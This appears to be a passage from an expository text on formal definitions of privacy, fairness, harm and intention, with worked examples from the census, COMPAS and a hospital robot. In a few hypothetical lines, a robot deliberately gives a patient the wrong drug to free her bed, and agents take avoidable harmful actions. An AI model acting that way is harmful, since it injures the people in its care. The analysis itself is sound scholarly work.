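The hospital can still learn about the nurses as a group. If a fraction *p* of them have taken medicine, the expected fraction who say yes is ¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*) = ¼ + *p*/2. If 400 of the 1,000 say yes, the hospital estimates that *p* is 0.3, or 300 nurses. The randomness of the coins gives this estimate a standard error of about 27 nurses.

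If the nurses trust a survey firm with their true answers, the firm can get a much more accurate estimate by adding noise once, to the total. Dwork and colleagues use random noise *y* with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|*y*|). One nurse can change the total by at most 1, which changes the density of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. With the same ε of ln 3, the standard error is about 1.3 nurses.

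### Composition and post-processing

Two theorems made the definition usable in practice. One concerns repeated releases of data, where earlier rules could fail. A rule called *k*-anonymity requires each combination of identifying details in a table, such as age group and postcode, to occur at least *k* times. Suppose Alice visits two hospitals about the same illness, and both publish *k*-anonymous tables. Everyone who matches her details has asthma or diabetes in one table, and diabetes or epilepsy in the other. Neither table alone reveals her illness, but together they show that she has diabetes. The course notes *Privacy in Statistics and Machine Learning Lecture 4* use *k*-anonymity to illustrate this weakness.

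Differential privacy also gets weaker with each release, but at a known rate. If the hospital surveys its nurses twice with fresh coins, a nurse who has taken medicine says yes both times with probability 9/16, and one who hasn't does so with probability 1/16. The ratio is 9, or e^(2 ln 3), so the two values of ε add up. The values add in general, even when the second question depends on the answer to the first. Dwork and colleagues compare ε to a "privacy budget" that a series of queries uses up. An engineer can therefore build a large system out of small private steps and calculate a guarantee for the whole.

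The other theorem concerns what happens after publication. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes differential privacy as immune to post-processing. Suppose an attacker runs a program on the published output, hoping for a result in a set *T*. Let *S* be the set of outputs for which the program's result is in *T*. The definition already limits how much one person's data can affect the probability of *S*, so the same limit applies to *T*. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and any amount of outside information, whereas Rabin's encryption theorem depended on the assumption that factoring is hard.

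### What the definition leaves out

Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so differential privacy doesn't count this as a loss of privacy. Mary also benefits, because she joins a programme to stop smoking.

Drawing the line here makes sense because medical research exists to discover facts of this kind. But the definition leaves out some things that people call invasions of privacy. A shop might study the purchases of a million consenting customers, find a pattern that predicts pregnancy, and then send baby adverts to a woman who has told nobody she is pregnant. The published pattern can satisfy the definition. Whether the shop has wronged her depends on what it may infer and do, which the definition doesn't cover. The definition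 also doesn't restrict what a trusted survey firm does with the true answers in its own files.

Somebody must also decide what counts as one person's data. The 2006 definition compares databases that differ in a single row. If a hospital's database has one row per visit, a patient with ten visits has ten rows, and the guarantee for her as a person is 10ε. With ε = ln 3 for each row, the factor of 3 becomes 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Similarly, if five relatives in a database share an inherited condition, the guarantee for that fact about the family is 5ε, although each relative has ε.

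The theorems hold for every value of ε, even values so large that the bound is almost worthless. Dwork and colleagues describe ε as "a parameter chosen by policy". Microsoft and the US Census Bureau chose very different values. According to the survey *Anonymization*, Microsoft used ε = 0.2 for each user when it published estimates of broadband coverage in about 32,000 US zip codes.

### The 2020 US census

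Federal law requires the US Census Bureau to keep census answers confidential. For the 2010 census, it swapped some households' records between places and then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks, which can have as few as one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of published tables. Each published count limits what the records can be, and enough counts may leave only one possibility. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from published data alone that the reconstruction, with ages grouped into ranges, was perfect.

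These were the records after swapping, and they had no names. Critics argued that linking them to real people worked no better than guessing. If nearly everyone on a block is white, guessing "white" will usually be right. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, for whom that guess is always wrong. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, they could infer the answers of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. Other critics said that reconstruction doesn't identify anyone because agencies withhold the riskiest figures. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) replies that the bureau hadn't withheld any from the 2010 tables in question.

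For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau switched to a system based on differential privacy. Its choice of ε changed greatly during testing. Planning documents set it at 0.25 for a 2018 trial (Census Bureau, 2019). The first four sets of demonstration data used 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for housing (Census Bureau, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). Many users complained about accuracy, and the bureau settled on a total of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts (Census Bureau, 2021).

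| Release | Total ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 trial | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| First four demonstration sets | 4.5 | 90 |
| April 2021 demonstration set | 12.2 | about 200,000 |
| Final redistricting data | 19.61 | about 330 million |

A bound that lets someone's odds change by a factor of 330 million is no protection by itself, because it would allow an attacker to go from a one-in-a-million suspicion to near certainty. This is the worst case across all the tables together, and the real risk may be far smaller. Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 system defeated their reconstruction attack. But that result is evidence about the attack they tested, and the definition was attractive mainly because it also covered attacks nobody had tested.

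The bureau's system also departed from the simple definition. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains that the system used a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, so the values of e^ε in the table are only approximate guides. As a matter of policy, the system also left some statistics out of the privacy accounting, including each state's exact population. If one person moves from Ohio to Texas, both published totals change with certainty, which no finite ε allows.

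Many users thought even this amount of noise was too much. Ruggles (2024), in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, objects that the system adds deliberate error to every population figure for areas smaller than a state. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house that had at most five residents but appeared in the data with 14. Errors like this matter less for larger areas. Duchin, Matthews and Suwal (2022), in *Census TopDown*, tested the effect on redistricting using reconstructed Texas data. They found "reassuring evidence" that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerably equal populations and detect racially polarized voting. Boyd and Sarathy (2022), in *Differential Perspectives*, attribute the conflict to "epistemic disconnects" between the two sides. This seems right, since people who had always treated census figures as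 facts now had to treat them as estimates, although earlier censuses contained deliberate changes too.

The dispute then moved to the courts and the government. Alabama officials sued before the data came out, but their case ended without stopping the new system, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026) reports that a later suit by the law group America First Legal sought to revise the 2020 figures. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned noise from all new Census Bureau statistics in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The bureau must now prefer "coarsening", such as rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

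A procedure that uses no randomness cannot be differentially private unless its output is the same for all data. If the output depends on the data, you can change the data one person at a time until the output changes. At that step, the probability of some output goes from 1 to 0, which violates the definition for every finite ε. For example, if a procedure rounds populations to the nearest ten and a block goes from 14 residents to 15, the published figure goes from 10 to 20. Anyone who knows about the other 14 residents then learns whether the fifteenth lives there.

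The ban does not depend on a flaw in the theorems. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trusted. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that officials have also said advanced methods are hard to explain, and it calls the balance between accuracy, confidentiality and detail a policy choice. But the bureau accepts that under the new policy it may publish less about small areas and groups, and Abowd told reporters that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The 2020 figures remain unchanged, and a later administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

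### COMPAS and three conditions for fairness

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, which concluded that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally good at predicting reoffending in both groups. ProPublica's own figures, which count a medium or high score as a flag and a new charge within two years as reoffending, supported both claims fairly well:

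| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value (share of flagged people who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders flagged) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders not flagged) | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe took fairness to mean equal positive predictive value (PPV), so that flagged defendants in both groups are equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica objected to the unequal error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged.

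Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that these conditions are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*, and write FPR and FNR for the two error rates. The program correctly flags *np*(1 − FNR) people. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the *n*(1 − *p*) people who don't reoffend gives

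FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates will usually differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, and that half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
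| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

We could instead require equal error rates, by raising group B's false positive rate to 20%. The program would then flag 160 people in group B who weren't going to reoffend, 120 more than before, without helping anyone in group A. Only half of the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 80% in group A.

With ProPublica's base rates, the formula also implies that even if COMPAS had equal PPV and equal FNR for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, and the difference in false negative rates accounts for most of the excess.

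COMPAS produces scores from 1 to 10, and the conflict remains even if they aren't converted into a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, shows this using scores that are probabilities and three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who don't.

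A few lines of algebra show the conflict. Let *y* be the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of people who don't. Calibration implies that the average score of the whole group equals its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Rearranging gives

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

Both groups must have the same *x* and *y*. If their base rates differ, *p*/(1 − *p*) differs too, so the equation can hold for both groups only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Everyone who reoffends then has a score of 1, and everyone else has a score of 0. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

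The yes-or-no version has another exception, although real risk scores are nowhere near good enough for it to apply. A program that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Such a program can miss 30% of reoffenders in each and still meet all of Chouldechova's conditions.

Privacy research also began with an impossibility theorem. After Dwork's proof, researchers replaced Dalenius's goal with a weaker one, a case of explication in which the new concept covers a narrow part of the old. Many could accept this because the original goal would have ruled out useful statistics altogether. The fairness theorems start from axioms, and people find it harder to agree on which axiom to drop because each protects different people. Equal false positive rates matter to defendants who won't reoffend, and equal PPV matters to a judge who has to know how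 likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend.

### Do the fairness theorems formalize the wrong thing?

Some philosophers think that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, so there was never a real conflict. Brian Hedden argued this in 2021 with an example about people who toss coins of known bias. In a simple version, 400 people in each of two rooms toss a coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. The bias is printed on each coin, and a program predicts heads for every 75% coin. In room A, 200 people have a 75% coin, and in room B only 80 do. On average, 200 people in room A get tails, and the program wrongly predicted heads for 50 of them, or 25%. In room B, 260 get tails, and the program was wrong about 20 of them, or 8%. Yet the program doesn't seem to have treated anyone unfairly, since it used the best possible information and ignored which room each person was in.

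This is a strong argument against using equal error rates as a definition of fairness. It doesn't refute the theorems, though, because it is a reason to give up one of their conditions. Defenders of error rates can also reply that defendants, unlike the coins, aren't labeled with their true risk, and that the records a program learns from are partly produced by the police.

Suppose half the people in both groups reoffend, but the police catch every reoffender in group A and only 40% of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 20%, as in the worked example. A program with equal PPV and equal FNR on these records would have false positive rates of 20% and 5%, and the whole difference would come from policing. The true base rates are equal, so the theorem doesn't rule out meeting all three conditions for actual reoffending. But nobody could use arrest records alone to check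 whether a program met them. The algebra is correct for whichever outcome we choose, but applying results about arrests to reoffending depends heavily on the bridging assumption that an arrest record is a good proxy for reoffending.

Another objection is that fairness depends on what people do with a prediction. If a flag sends a defendant to jail before trial, an innocent person flagged by mistake can lose their job. If a flag instead gets the defendant a free lift to court and a text message the day before, someone flagged by mistake may be glad of it, and the people with a complaint are those the program failed to flag. A court could therefore make the conflict much less serious by changing the consequences of a flag, without changing the program. Choices like this one come before any theorem, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogues the choices and assumptions behind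 different definitions of fairness.

Supporters of the theorems can accept all this. The same arithmetic applies to a court and to a hospital that gives scarce intensive-care beds to flagged patients, and the hospital has no kinder way to use the beds. In either place, if base rates differ between groups and some flags are mistaken, a vendor cannot deliver both equal predictive value and equal error rates.

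## Harm

On the simplest definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, and a structural causal model can turn it into a calculation. However, the account gives odd results in some well-known cases.

Sometimes the harm would have happened anyway, which philosophers call preemption. Ben Bradley imagined Batman dropping dead of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and by the simple definition it didn't harm him. The robot that gave penicillin to an allergic patient raises the same problem, because a nurse would otherwise have given it and the patient would have reacted either way.

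The definition also counts too much as harm. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the definition Batman has harmed him, although most people would say that Batman only failed to do him a favour.

Other cases combine a benefit with an injury. Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. Betty would have drowned otherwise, so under the simple definition she is not harmed. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin disagrees, because Veronica could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm. The dispute is about which alternative to compare the rescue with.

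Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions. In 2022, two groups of researchers instead published formal definitions of harm that keep the comparison and add to it.

### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what an agent did with a default action, which whoever applies the definition has to choose. Suppose the robot takes action *a* and the outcome for the patient is *y*. Let *U* be a utility function, which gives a number to each action and outcome according to how good they are for her. Leaving out background facts about the patient, the harm is

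*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*(ā) = *y*′ | *a*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(ā, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *y*)},

where ā is the default action, *Y*(ā) is the outcome it would have had, and the sum runs over the possible values *y*′. The probability takes account of what actually happened, just as the patient's reaction to penicillin showed that she was allergic. If the default would have been worse for her, the harm is zero. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, and averaging over outcomes gives the harm to expect before acting.

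The main example from Richens and colleagues compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a robot that considered only survival rates would be indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer treatment 1 because nobody who dies after it would have survived untreated.

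To calculate the harm, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 2 harms a patient who is allergic to it and would have recovered untreated. If the allergy is unrelated to the chance of recovery, the probability of this harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
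| Live, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0% | 30% | 40% |

For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 30 points, which is the gain in survival. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility from the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. They suggest subtracting λ*h* from the utility, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. With any λ above zero, the robot prefers treatment 1.

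They also applied this to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials, with a dose of zero as the default. Harm here means symptoms worse than they would have been without the drug. Side effects don't count, because the utility function includes only symptoms. A dose somewhat below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

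### A theorem about objectives that ignore counterfactuals

Ordinary reward functions score each action and outcome regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues call these factual objectives. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, there is a change in the environment after which an agent maximizing that objective may take strictly harmful actions, even if the agent has retrained in the new environment.

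The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that how good each action is for the patient depends partly on its outcome. More exactly, for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. The second assumption is weak, though it would fail if a patient would rather die with treatment than live without it. The proof also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

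An imaginary second hospital, where the two treatments swap roles, shows how the proof works. There, treatment 1 kills 10% of patients, all of whom would have lived untreated, and treatment 2 kills nobody who would have lived. Survival is still 80% with either treatment and 50% with neither. A factual objective depends only on actions and outcomes, and these have the same probabilities in both hospitals, so it must rank the treatments the same way in both. If it ranks treatment 1 higher, the robot does needless harm in the second hospital, and if it ranks treatment 2 higher, the robot does so in the first.

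The theorem's statement omits an exception. An objective that always favours the default action can never be strictly harmful, because the default causes no harm compared with itself. The proof avoids this case by limiting the options it compares. The exception is unattractive, since a robot that never treated anyone would let 30 more patients in every hundred die.

A more serious difficulty is that the robot has to know which hospital it is in. It can't learn this from survival figures, even from a randomized trial, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The figures are compatible with either treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation requires a causal model, and they suggest using an upper bound on harm when the model is unknown. Here the bound is 20% for both treatments, so the robot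 would be indifferent again. A counterfactual objective can do better only if the robot already knows something about how patients die, such as that the deaths after treatment 2 are allergic reactions.

### Actual causation and a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a theory of when one event caused another. They add a default utility *d*, a level of well-being that serves as the standard for the situation. Doing *x* harms someone if

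- the actual outcome has a utility below *d*, and
- for some alternative *x*′, doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, we change *x* to *x*′, where we may hold some other variables at their actual values, and see whether the outcome changes. In the penicillin case, the equation was *R* = *A* × (*G* + *N*), where *R* is the reaction, *A* the allergy, *G* the robot's dose and *N* the nurse's. The robot gave the drug, so the nurse didn't, and *N* was 0. If we hold *N* at 0 and change *G* to 0, there is no reaction. The robot's dose therefore caused the reaction, and if *d* is the utility of a patient who has no reaction, the robot harmed her. Batman's heart attack likewise harmed him, because we can hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him.

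Given the default utility, Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin has no reason to expect them, so *d* is his utility without them, and he isn't below it. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, *d* could reasonably include the clubs, and keeping them would then be a harm. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a waiter who gets no tip. The causal structure is the same everywhere, but this seems like a harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, and not in European countries where nobody expects one.

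Whether the rescue harmed Betty depends on which options the model includes. If Veronica could only leave Betty or pull her out by the arm, she did not harm her, because the only alternative was worse. If a rescue without injury was also possible, the answer depends on the default utility *d*. Veronica harmed Betty if *d* is the utility of being safe and uninjured, but not if it is the utility of drowning. Beckers and colleagues find the lower default defensible, since a drowning person presumably cares only about getting out alive.

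They also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. If the car's only options were to steer into the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add this option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition clarifies what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but it doesn't settle who is right.

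### The hospital robot under both definitions

Here are three cases on the ward. In the last one, the reaction is much worse than the original illness.

| What the robot does | Simple definition | Definition with a default action | Definition with a default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives penicillin to an allergic patient when a nurse would have done so | No harm | Harm, if only the direct effect counts | Harm, if the default is having no reaction |
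| Doesn't bring a patient a spare pillow | Harm | No harm, if the default is not bringing one | No harm, if the default is having no spare pillow |
| Gives the standard drug, which causes a rare allergic reaction | Harm | No harm if the default is the standard drug, harm if it is no drug | Harm, if the default is having no reaction |

To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues use a version of their definition that counts only some causal paths. It includes the direct effect of the robot's dose on the patient but excludes the dose's effect on what the nurse does. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because nothing determines which paths to count.

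Two cases that Richens and colleagues describe suggest that some freedom in defining harm is unavoidable. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a more effective thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly, because she has no other way to stop Eve from torturing him to death. Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob in the first case, and some philosophers argue that she didn't in the second. But the two cases have the same equations and utilities, so a definition based only on these must give the same verdict in both. Reaching different verdicts requires adding something, such as a choice of causal path or a different default. This small impossibility proof depends on accepting both intuitions.

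Beckers and colleagues raise the rare reaction in the table as an objection. If the standard drug is the default action, giving it is harmless by definition, even when it nearly kills the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison and doesn't have to be what a good doctor would do. For this question, they would choose giving no drug as the baseline.

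The two definitions disagree more clearly about the two treatments with 80% survival. Suppose the robot could give treatment 1, treatment 2 or neither, and *d* is the utility of survival. With a default utility, treatment 1 harms anyone who dies after it but would have survived treatment 2. If the allergy is unrelated to everything else about the patient, this is 20% × 80% = 16% of patients. Treatment 2 also harms 16%, because 20% of patients are allergic to it and 80% of those would have survived treatment 1. With no treatment as the default action, the figures were 0% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2. Both definitions give 0% and 10% if the model allows only the chosen treatment or nothing.

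Richens and colleagues also think that the causation test counts some harmless behavior as harmful. In one example, a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't swim out to him. One sniper shoots the soldier because nobody is attempting a rescue, and a second sniper would have shot him if anyone had. The officer couldn't have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the test counts the officer as having harmed the soldier.

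Measuring harm against a default utility can also miss a harm. Suppose the robot loses $20 of a patient's money and a nurse replaces it from her own pocket. The patient ends up no worse off than she could expect, so by this measure the robot hasn't harmed her, however careless it was. Counting only the robot's direct effect on her money gives a harm of $20.

### Where the value judgements enter

Someone has to choose the default, the utility function and the options in the model before applying either definition. The two nurses who disagree about morphine for a dying patient would choose different utilities. If comfort matters more than an extra day of life, giving the morphine is better for the patient than the default of giving none, and the harm is zero. If the extra day matters more, the same dose is a harm, and the calculation is correct in both cases. Beckers and colleagues regard this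 flexibility as an advantage, and treat disagreement about euthanasia as disagreement about the right default.

It helps to know when two people who seem to disagree about harm actually disagree about a baseline. But this flexibility makes a proof that a robot never causes harm only as good as these choices. A developer could get a valid but worthless proof by setting *d* to the lowest possible utility, because no outcome can fall below it. The same happens if the default action is whatever the robot would do anyway, because its harm is then always zero.

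### Several treatments and harms that nobody can observe

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a problem with comparing treatments two at a time. In their hypothetical example, patients with latent tuberculosis can receive strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or no treatment. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst (1) to best (6).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
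| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose a hospital switches treatments whenever the new one, compared with the current one, benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics benefit at least half of patients compared with no treatment, so the hospital adopts them. Weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones, so the hospital switches again. But at least two-thirds of patients are now worse off than they would have been with no treatment. The comparisons form a cycle, as the three nurses' opinions about side effects did.

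Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its average utility is lower than the current treatment's. Averages can't form a circle, and a trial can measure them. With the ranks as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5, so none is harmful. But this definition can't distinguish the two treatments with 80% survival, and distinguishing them was the original reason for using counterfactuals. Measuring every treatment's expected harm against one fixed default, such as no treatment, also avoids the circle. Each treatment then has a single figure, but the hospital has to defend its choice of default.

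The definition that Sawant and Stensrud criticize counts the patients whom a treatment harms but does not measure how much each of them loses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the definition to several actions and measures both the share of people harmed and the average size of their loss.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, separate the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through side effects. In one example, the direct effect makes half of the patients worse off and the side effects make up for it, while the other half are harmed by the side effects and helped by the direct effect. Nobody ends up worse off overall, yet each path harms half of the patients. Whether this treatment counts as harmful therefore depends on which path is chosen, and Beckers and colleagues objected to having to make that choice.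 Yan and colleagues also show that even a randomized trial gives only upper and lower bounds on these harms. Information about patients, such as their age, can narrow the bounds.

An AI system that tries to avoid harm must use its own model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore defines a decision's expected harm relative to that model. A robot whose model is wrong could keep expected harm at zero and still harm patients.

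### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no formal specification can capture harm completely. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let *O* be the true classification of states as harmful or not. Its entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about whether a state is harmful. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification *I* removes. The theorem is that

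*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*)

whenever harm is "external" to the specification. The difference between the two sides is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the specification, so the theorem amounts to saying that some uncertainty always remains.

The paper only sketches a proof, which has two premises. The first is that harm contains information that the specification lacks, because harm is external to it. The second is that a perfect specification would determine harm fully, and so would lack nothing. It follows that no specification of harm can be perfect, but the first premise already assumes this. Something can be external to a description that captures it completely. If I toss a fair coin and write down the result, the coin is external to the note, yet the note contains the full 1 bit of entropy in the toss. To prove the theorem, Young would have to show separately that harm,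 unlike the coin, always contains something that no specification can include.

The paper also defines "semantic entropy", which measures how much people vary in what they mean by a word. Young conjectures that if this is above zero, no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about harm. The supporting argument infers from *H*(*O*) being above zero that a specification must miss something, and the coin is a counterexample to this too. *O* puts every state into one of two classes, which presupposes that every question about harm has an answer, yet the paper proposes to measure its entropy by how much people disagree. When the two nurses disagree about morphine, there may be no single *O* for a specification to match. Young accepts that two classes may be too few and that others could challenge the proof's assumptions.

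Open texture is a better reason to doubt that anyone will ever specify harm completely, since speakers haven't settled how the word applies to cases they have never met. But a guarantee may not need a complete specification. Suppose 10% of states are harmful. A cautious specification forbids half of all states, including every harmful one. A more precise one forbids 90% of the harmful states and nothing else.

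| | Cautious | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful states it permits | None | One in ten |
| Harmless states it forbids | 44% | None |
| *I*(*O*; *I*) / *H*(*O*) | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Young proposes the ratio in the last row as a measure of safety, where a lower value means a more dangerous system. Here the specification that prevents all harm has the lower ratio. It forbids so many harmless states that it contains little information about which states are harmful, and this makes the robot less useful but no less safe. So even if the theorem were true, it would not rule out a conservative guarantee. Such a guarantee could still fail if some harm lay outside the forbidden set, as might happen with a drug that changes what the patient wants.

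## Intention and deception

People judge a harm differently if someone caused it on purpose. A robot that gives a patient the wrong drug to free up her bed has a much more serious fault than one that does so because of a labelling error. Researchers have tried to define this difference formally and have based a definition of deception on it, but they haven't agreed on one account. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and mentions a leading textbook that calls the attempt "the road to hell".

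In alignment, "intent" can refer either to what a person meant by an instruction or to what an agent is aiming at. The definitions below are about an agent's aims. What a person meant is harder to formalize. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to keep the patients comfortable overnight. We might establish that her aim was for them to sleep without pain, but still not know whether she meant the robot to wake a sleeping patient for a scheduled painkiller. If she never considered this, there may be no answer, and if we ask her now, she may be making a new decision instead of reporting what she meant. An agent's aims are easier to study because we can list the agent's options, vary the outcomes and work out what it would choose.

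### Blame and intention in the trolley problem

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from structural causal models. They add probabilities, to represent uncertainty about what an action will do, and a utility function for the agent. Let P(φ; *a*) be the probability of a bad outcome φ if the agent does *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be what *a* costs the agent. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* for φ, compared with an alternative *a*′, is

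max{0, P(φ; *a*) − P(φ; *a*′)} × (*N* − max{0, *c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*)}) / *N*,

where *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative.

The first factor measures how much difference the agent could have made. The second reduces the blame if the better action was costly. Suppose Bob lets Tom die when he could have saved Tom by giving up his own life. The first factor is 1. If Bob's life counts as a cost of 99 and *N* is 100, his degree of blameworthiness is only 0.01, but if *N* is 1,000 it is about 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective. They also let the modeller choose the probabilities. For a doctor who didn't read a drug's warnings, they would use the probabilities he would have assigned after reading them.

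In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. If pulling the lever is no burden, anyone who pulls it has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the man's death, since he would otherwise have lived. But most people would say that his death was an unintended side effect. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five people, so they survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. People typically find pulling the lever less acceptable in this version, although the number of deaths is the same.

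Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by asking what the agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables if fixing them at the values they would have under *a* makes another action at least as good for the agent as *a*. The set must also be minimal, so leaving out any variable would change the result. Suppose an agent who wants as few deaths as possible pulls the lever, which leads to one death. The agent intends an outcome of pulling it if guaranteeing that outcome would reduce the deaths from not pulling to one or none.

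| Version | Guaranteed outcome | Deaths if nobody pulls the lever | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | The five survive | 0 | Yes |
| No loop | The man dies | 6 | No |
| Loop, with separate variables for the collision and the death | The trolley hits the man | 1 | Yes |
| Loop, with separate variables for the collision and the death | The man dies | 6 | No |
| Loop, with one variable for both | The man dies | 1 | Yes |

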